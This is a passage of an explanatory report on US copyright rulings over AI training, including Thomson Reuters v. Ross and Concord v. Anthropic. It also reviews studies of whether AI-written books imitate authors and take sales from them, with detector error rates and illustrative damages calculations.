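The most important ruling since 2025 came from a different appeals court, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Ross Intelligence sold a legal search engine that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, using thousands of headnotes to frame the legal questions in them. Each memo paired a question with several passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. Ross's software learned from the memos which passages suit which questions.

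The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its use wasn't fair. The Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and said of the headnotes that Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor by using them for a highly similar purpose".

Ross lost even though its product never showed customers the headnotes it had copied. Customers typed in a question and got back passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. Ross's loss is the best appellate support so far for the publishers' argument that a competing product can count against fair use even if it does not itself infringe. It is also hard to reconcile with a broad reading of *Connectix*. Bibas had set aside the Ninth Circuit's cases because they concerned computer code.

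The ruling doesn't establish dilution, however. Ross was one company selling lawyers the same service as Westlaw. It advertised direct comparisons with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross's side conceded at oral argument that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user. Google can reply that people use Gemini for many things besides replacing novels. The judges also didn't need to add up small losses from thousands of unrelated works, as they would for the seaside mystery. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's AI generated no text and that headnotes involve relatively little creativity. The second point seems to help the publishers somewhat, since novels are more creative and get stronger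 protection.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Breaking court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI* explains that Bibas counted two kinds of harm, the threat to Westlaw itself and the threat to a potential market in AI training data. He thus counted possible licence fees, which Alsup and Chhabria refused to do. This doesn't contradict their rulings, because he didn't consider Ross's use transformative.

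Copyright owners and their critics disagree about how broadly the decision applies. Madigan (2026) states the Copyright Alliance's view in the title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect words that are almost the only way to express an idea.

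The Third Circuit had reached the opposite result five months earlier in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which did not involve AI training. UpCodes republished technical standards that had become part of building codes. The court held that this was probably fair use, and Sterne Kessler attributes the result to the owner's failure to prove that UpCodes had usurped its market. The publishers can't count on a judge to infer from *Ross* that they have lost sales.

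### Song lyrics before Judge Lee

Lee is also deciding *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing over Claude's use of song lyrics. In March 2025 she denied the publishers a preliminary injunction. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that they had shown no lost deals or worse terms in their existing licensing markets, and that she thought their claims about an AI licensing market were speculative. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Wins Early Round in Music Publisher AI Copyright Case* (2025) quotes her objection that they were asking her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before the question of fair use was settled. She didn't rule on fair use, but her order suggests that Hachette and Elsevier would need detailed evidence to get an injunction from her.

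The case has since reached summary judgment. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers want Judge Lee to find that Anthropic infringed 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's outputs, and to reject fair use for each. Anthropic replied that training is fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

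Anthropic also said it had no particular need for these lyrics. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) describes the publishers' response that this defeats Anthropic's fair use defence. They have a point, since a company that didn't need a work has less reason to copy it. But the same statement would weaken a claim of dilution. If Claude would write equally good songs without these 499, copying them didn't cause any competition from Claude's songs. Google could make a similar statement about any one novel, but that might undermine its reason for copying the whole book.

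Lee's comments at two hearings were mixed. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that on 21 October she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. If she rules that way, Google will argue that Gemini's blends of many authors' styles have an even stronger claim to fair use. Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Judges often test an argument at a hearing and then reject it, so neither remark reliably predicts her ruling. She had apparently not ruled by early December.

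On 4 November, a California judge also dismissed a second lyrics suit, which covered more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* says the music publishers may amend their complaint.

### Rulings in New York and at the pleading stage

Judge Sidney Stein may give the first New York ruling on dilution, in the authors' and newspapers' case against OpenAI. His October 2025 decision on ChatGPT's summaries concerned similarity, not market harm. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) reports that he gave the parties until 6 November 2026 to file final summary judgment briefs, with no hearing date. Preska sits in the same court, so she would surely read his decision closely.

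Judge Colleen McMahon, also of that court, took a broad view of summaries in *Advance Local v. Cohere* in November 2025. News publishers said that Cohere's AI models gave users "substitutive summaries", detailed enough to replace the articles. Cohere asked her to dismiss that part of the infringement claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* explains that she refused, relying on 75 examples. Fifty allegedly contained verbatim copying, and the other 25 mixed copied phrases with close paraphrase. She declined to set a minimum amount of copying.

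The publishers alleged that Cohere's summaries went beyond facts by "parroting the piece's organization, writing style, and punctuation". McMahon relied on that allegation, but the summaries also contained phrases from the articles, so the decision does not establish that style alone is protected. As in *Steinberg*, the similar style strengthened a claim about copied details. The decision is more useful to Elsevier for showing that a summary of a largely factual work can infringe if it keeps enough of the author's wording. Elsevier would still need to produce examples like the ones in that case.

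McMahon also allowed trademark claims over invented articles that Cohere's models attributed to real publishers. Elsevier complains about invented articles too, but it hasn't brought a trademark claim. McMahon had no reason to consider the fourth factor on a motion to dismiss.

In April 2026, Judge Charles Breyer in California let authors continue a lawsuit over AI training against the software company Databricks. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports he found enough support for their allegation that the company had copied their books. Such rulings let cases proceed but don't help predict how a judge will treat dilution.

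| Case | Latest stage | Result | Market harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Third Circuit, September 2026 | Not fair use | Direct competition from a product that showed none of the copied text |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Summary judgment hearings, October 2026 | No ruling yet | In 2025 Lee called harm to an AI licensing market speculative |
| *In re OpenAI* | Summary judgment briefs, November 2026 | No fair use ruling yet | Stein has yet to address dilution |
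| *Advance Local v. Cohere* | Motion to dismiss, November 2025 | Publishers' claims continue | Not decided; detailed summaries may infringe |
| *In re Google* | Class certification argued | No ruling by 19 October 2026 | Not decided |
| Authors' case against Databricks | Motion to dismiss, April 2026 | Authors' claims continue | Not decided |

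## What evidence is there that AI text takes sales from human authors?

Neither the authors in *Kadrey v. Meta* nor the publishers suing Google have offered much evidence of lost sales. Researchers have produced better evidence, showing that AI models can convincingly imitate well-known authors in short passages, and that AI-written books make up a large share of new books on Amazon and do sell. It's less clear that this reduces human authors' earnings, and these studies don't measure how much of any loss comes from training on copyrighted books.

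### Can a model imitate an author well enough to compete?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of 50 award-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, with imitations by 28 people. Nearly all were students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each person or model wrote up to 450 words in an author's voice, working from a description of a real passage, notes on the author's style and 20 sample excerpts.

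Readers then saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose either the better-written passage or, when shown the author's original, the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates from an online research panel. They made 10,920 judgements.

The researchers tested two kinds of AI imitation. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the prompt alone. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a narrower set of text. They bought ebooks of the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short excerpts and trained a separate model for each author to turn a description of an excerpt back into the excerpt. They kept the passages they based the test on out of the training data.

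The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompting are conversions from the paper's odds ratios.

| Test | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, closer to the author's style | About 29% | About 51% |
| Prompting, better written | About 27% | About 57% |
| Fine-tuning, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning, better written | 58% | 70% |

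Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. The general readers already thought the prompted passages slightly better written, although they hardly agreed on which ones. For 28 of the 30 authors, readers chose the fine-tuned model's writing over the human imitations more than half the time. The models' passages shared little wording with the original books, so they weren't copied from them.

The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author. The expert writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the cost of the human work of turning raw text into a readable novel.

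Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon think these results undermine Judge Chhabria's guess that AI competition poses little threat to well-known authors. They also say their findings bear on all four of the questions he left open, including the effect on sales. That seems to overstate the findings, because nobody in the experiment bought anything. The experiment also compared AI text with other people's imitations of Atwood rather than with her own writing. A reader who prefers a model's imitation to a graduate student's may still prefer *The Handmaid's Tale* to both.

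### How a fine-tuned model differs from Gemini

Each fine-tuned model in the experiment was trained to write like one author. Gemini is a general model, and a user who wants Becky Lomax's voice has to ask for it, so the experiment's prompted models are the closer comparison. Those models received 20 excerpts and a description of the style, which is more help than Gemini got from the words "Lomax/Moon-inspired". The experts still preferred the human passage almost three times out of four.

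Fine-tuning also involves a second round of copying, usually by someone other than the model's developer. If a self-published novelist fine-tuned a model on Turow's books and sold the results, it would be hard to say how much of the harm came from Google's original training and how much from the novelist's fine-tuning.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon argue that a model fine-tuned on one author's books to imitate that author should not qualify for fair use, but that a general model has a stronger claim to it. As one compromise, they suggest allowing general training if developers block non-parody imitations of individual authors.

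Two points favour the publishers. People who buy books probably resemble the general readers more than the experts, and the general readers liked the prompted writing. The models are also several generations old, so current ones may need less help to imitate an author well.

### Later tests and longer stories

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* had similar results. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and the AI passage in 62% when it was fine-tuned. But the study isn't an independent replication, because two of the same researchers ran it with the same 28 experts, and only the 131 general readers were different. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

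A *New York Times* quiz provides more independent support. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon report that more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages without knowing which was which, and 54% preferred the AI ones. People who take a newspaper's quiz aren't a random sample of book buyers. But a cheap book can compete with an expensive one without being better, so the result would be worrying for authors even if readers had liked both equally.

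None of this shows that readers would enjoy a whole AI-written novel, which needs a plot as well as good sentences. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with stories that five models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. Software could tell the two apart by their narrative choices, even after editing had removed differences in style. An imitation might therefore match an author's voice for a page and still tell the story in a recognisably artificial way. But readers may not mind these differences, since the software did not measure quality.

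In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an analysis flagged about 78% of the text as AI-generated. If the analysis was right, a largely AI-written novel had been good enough for a major publisher to accept.

### The "Success" study

The publishers appear to rely on Fraiman's *77% of all “Success” Self-Help Books on Amazon are Likely AI* (2026) for their claim about Amazon's "Success" self-help category. The study is by Originality.ai, which sells AI detection software and published it on 28 January 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

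Originality.ai looked at 844 English-language paperbacks published between 31 August and 28 November 2025 that had an average rating of at least four stars. Its software flagged the sample pages of 651 of them (77%) as probably AI-written.

Originality.ai says in *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It* that this version of its detector, Lite 1.0.2, wrongly flags 0.5% of human writing, but the true rate may be higher. The research group Epoch AI tested another version, Turbo 3.0.2, on 495 human-written passages from before ChatGPT and found that it wrongly flagged 19, or about 4%. Sixteen of those errors were among the 165 fiction passages. The company's own figure for that version was 1.5%. An earlier academic audit found a lower rate than Epoch AI did, with Originality.ai wrongly flagging at most 1% of longer human texts, according to The Decoder.

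Even a far higher error rate wouldn't change the result much. If the detector had wrongly flagged 10% of the human-written books and caught every AI-written one, the true number of AI books would be about 631, still three-quarters of the total.

The bigger problem is that the study counts only new books from one three-month period, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of all books on sale in the category came from AI. The detector also checked only sample pages, so a person may have written the rest of a flagged book.

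The study has no sales data either, only numbers of reviews. The flagged books had 26 reviews on average and the human-written ones 129, but a few reissued classics, including a self-help book from 1910, account for much of that gap. Without the 13 most-reviewed titles, the averages were seven for the flagged books and 17 for the human-written ones. So people read some of these AI books, though less than the human-written ones.

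### New books since 2022

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), the economists Reimers and Waldfogel found that about 100,000 new English-language ebooks appeared on Amazon each month until mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. They ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 of these books through the AI-text detector Pangram. The share with detected AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

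The growth varied by subject. Releases of travel books grew ninefold between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, more than in any other category, and travel also had one of the highest shares of AI text. Among the plaintiffs' books, Hachette's Moon travel guides therefore seem the most likely to face a large increase in competing titles. Releases of mysteries and thrillers nearly tripled. Releases of education and teaching books fell slightly, which offers Cengage little support, although Amazon's category isn't the same as the textbook market.

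Most of the AI books attract few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel use the number of customer ratings as a proxy for sales, after checking that the two are closely related. Adjusting for category and publication date, they estimate that an AI book gets about 61% fewer ratings than a human-written one. Over a third of the gap remains when they compare books by the same author. The rest seems to arise because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. The gap has been shrinking, but the influx of AI books hasn't improved the 200 most popular new books in each category each month.

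Detectors can miss AI text as well as wrongly flag human text. Epoch AI found that three leading detectors, including Pangram, caught almost everything models wrote from a simple prompt but missed 10% to 18% of passages imitating a particular author's style. Most of the misses were in science and blog writing, and Pangram caught all but one of the 99 fiction imitations. Fine-tuning is a more serious problem, since an earlier version of Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages in the reader experiment. The imitations most likely to compete with a named author may therefore be counted as human in these market studies.

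### Do the AI books sell?

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, by Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, including Ginsburg and Dhillon (2026), has the best sales data. The team ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, through the AI-text detector Pangram and matched the novels to daily sales. One of the five largest trade publishers supplied the sales data. The paper doesn't name the publisher, but Hachette is one of the five.

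| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold around launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% |

The team found a much lower share of AI-heavy books than Reimers and Waldfogel did for 2025, partly because the team left out books that barely sold and covered only fiction, where AI is less common than in travel or self-help. The two studies also define an AI book differently. Estimates of how common these books are depend on the detector, as *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cautions.

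AI-heavy books made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, but by the second quarter of 2026 they still accounted for about a fifth of all copies sold in the sample. The most successful one earned $643,000 in its first year, from about 80,000 sales. These figures fill one of the gaps in the publishers' complaint, which doesn't show that such books sell.

The research doesn't provide evidence about Gemini specifically, because the researchers can't tell which model wrote a book. They mention a romance writer, "Coral Hart", who reportedly published more than 200 novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel. Few publishers would want a novel that sold 250 copies, but those sales may be enough for someone who can produce four novels a week.

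### Have human authors lost sales?

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues also compared what novels published in 2023 and in 2025 earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. Among books with no detected AI text, average revenue fell in seven of the eight genres. Poor sales of AI novels can't explain the drop, because these averages exclude them. In the remaining group, which combined fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, revenue rose by 35%. AI had spread latest and least in that group, which is consistent with AI having caused the losses elsewhere.

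This is the strongest evidence of dilution in these studies, but the researchers themselves call their comparisons associational. There are several other possible explanations:

- More human authors may have started publishing too. Extra competition from people would also reduce the average book's revenue.
- Earnings rose for books published in 2024, both with and without AI text, before falling in 2025. AI books were already spreading quickly in 2024, so AI can't be the only influence.
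- One exception among eight genres could be a coincidence. A few popular fantasy series might have produced the same result.
- Authors may have changed groups. If successful writers began using AI, their sales would disappear from the group without it. Reimers and Waldfogel's findings make this less likely, since they found that weaker authors were the ones more inclined to adopt AI.

The paper's figures for overall growth are its least useful, because the sample contains no books from before January 2023. The number of released books grew 38-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only about ninefold. But the sample started almost empty, so it would have grown rapidly even if authors had published the same number of books every month. The paper's comparison of launch periods avoids this problem.

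One of the clearest signs of pressure is that books without AI text had a smaller lead over AI-heavy ones in genres with many books in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, so a mediocre AI novel has a better chance there than in a shop. Amazon also pays Kindle Unlimited authors from a shared pool, as in the Copyright Office's example of music royalties.

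This evidence mostly doesn't cover Turow, Jemisin and Hachette's other novelists, because nearly all the books in the sample were self-published. Readers who buy self-published romances by the dozen may switch authors more easily than Turow's readers do.

### Evidence of no loss

Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI has driven out established authors. In eight narrow categories, such as women sleuths and American travel, authors who started publishing before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards. Across Amazon, the number and popularity of human-written books stayed roughly stable.

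These results are weaker than they sound. An author whose books earn less might publish more of them to make up the difference, so output can rise while income falls. Ratings also don't measure losses from lower prices. Recent books haven't had time to collect many ratings, so the researchers had to estimate how many they will have after six years. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert found no effect on sales, but studied only a short period after one model's release.

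The two market studies could both be right, because one measures the number of books and their readers across all subjects, while the other measures revenue in self-published genre fiction. Genre novelists could be losing money while the number of human-written books remains stable.

Author surveys don't resolve the question. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 mostly self-published authors, 45% of whom used AI in their work. Human authors and AI users are therefore often the same people, and some of the money spent on AI-assisted books goes to working writers. Those writers may be earning more because they use AI, but the survey didn't ask about income.

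Studies of images have found clearer losses. Reimers and Waldfogel summarise research on a large stock image marketplace, where generative AI brought in more images but sharply displaced images made without it. In another study, artists who draw in anime and manga styles produced less after image generators became available. Books may or may not follow the same path later. They may not because many readers want a particular author, whereas a company that needs a picture of a handshake will accept almost any.

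### How much of a loss would come from the copying?

Even if human authors are losing sales to AI, the publishers would need to know how much of the loss results from developers training on unlicensed books. The following calculation uses invented numbers for a genre with 10,000 human-written titles.

| Step | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of the genre | $100 million | $100 million |
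| AI books' share of that revenue | 10% | 10% |
| Share of AI sales taken from human-written books | 40% | 80% |
| Share of that loss due to the unlicensed books | 25% | 100% |
| Loss due to the copying | $1 million | $8 million |
| Average loss per human-written title | $100 | $800 |

In the lower case, people spend $10 million on AI books. Without AI books, they would have spent $4 million of that on human-written books and saved the rest or spent it on something else. Books from a model trained without the unlicensed works would still have displaced $3 million of those sales, so the copying accounts for the other $1 million. The human-written titles earn $9,000 each on average, so the loss is about 1% in the lower case and 9% in the higher one.

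Publishers and retailers can supply the first number, and detectors can estimate the second. The 10% is close to what Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues found for AI-heavy novels around launch. The other two inputs are unknown. Even Reimers and Waldfogel, who estimate that AI books made readers 7% better off in 2025, took their figure for how readily readers swap one book for another from earlier research instead of measuring it for AI books. With other plausible figures, the benefit ranges from about 3% to 10%.

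The calculation also assumes that each dollar spent on an AI book reduces human authors' sales by at most a dollar. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, AI books cost $7.93 on average and human-written ones $16.53. A reader who buys an AI book instead of a human-written one at those prices reduces human authors' sales by about twice what the reader spent.

AI text may also compete with human authors' work without being sold. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examines people who have chatbots write fiction for them, some of whom repeatedly rework the same story. The paper suggests that this practice may not disrupt human-written fiction for now, partly because models do not easily reproduce the experience of a long novel.

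For actual damages, the publishers would also need to show what share of AI books came from Gemini. If that share were a fifth, the $100 per title would fall to $20.

### What would a convincing test compare?

Researchers could track sales of human-written books that were already on sale before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and compare genres where AI books later became common with genres where they didn't. As an invented example, suppose sales of older travel guides fell by 15% over three years and sales of older memoirs fell by 5%. If sales in the two genres had moved together before 2022, AI might have caused the extra ten-point drop.

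Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because their data start in January 2023. Hachette could start with its own records for the Moon guides. It would have to account for the pandemic, which disrupted travel just before the period that matters, and for travellers who now ask a chatbot about trails instead of looking for a book. The comparison couldn't easily isolate Gemini's effect, because rival models came out within months of one another. It also wouldn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of training on copyrighted books.

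That separation requires two models that differ only in whether their training included the disputed books. The reader experiment comes close, because it compared GPT-4o with and without extra training on an author's complete works, and the extra training produced a large improvement. But ordinary GPT-4o may already have trained on many of the same books, and an author's novels influence a model far more when they are the only material in a final round of training than when they are a tiny part of the original training data.

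Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases made up 41.6% of the text of bestselling AI-heavy novels and 37.2% of bestselling novels without AI text. This suggests that the AI novels draw slightly more on language found in books. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that a model copied any particular book, and the overlap is almost as high in novels without AI text.

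An experiment in an online bookshop could measure both unknown inputs. Suppose the shop shows 1,000 customers only human-written mysteries, and they buy 500. Another 1,000 see the same books plus mysteries from a model trained without the disputed books, and they buy 470 of the human-written ones. A third 1,000 see the same human-written books plus mysteries from the fully trained model, and they buy 460 human-written books and 100 AI ones. Human authors have then lost 40 sales for every 100 AI books sold, and 10 of those 40 are due to the disputed training. These invented results match the 40% and 25% in the lower case above.

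A real experiment would need far more customers to distinguish such small differences from chance. It would also need real prices, and should label the AI books for only some customers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon say they don't know whether their readers' preferences would change if the AI text were labeled, or whether people would buy the AI version anyway because it was cheaper.
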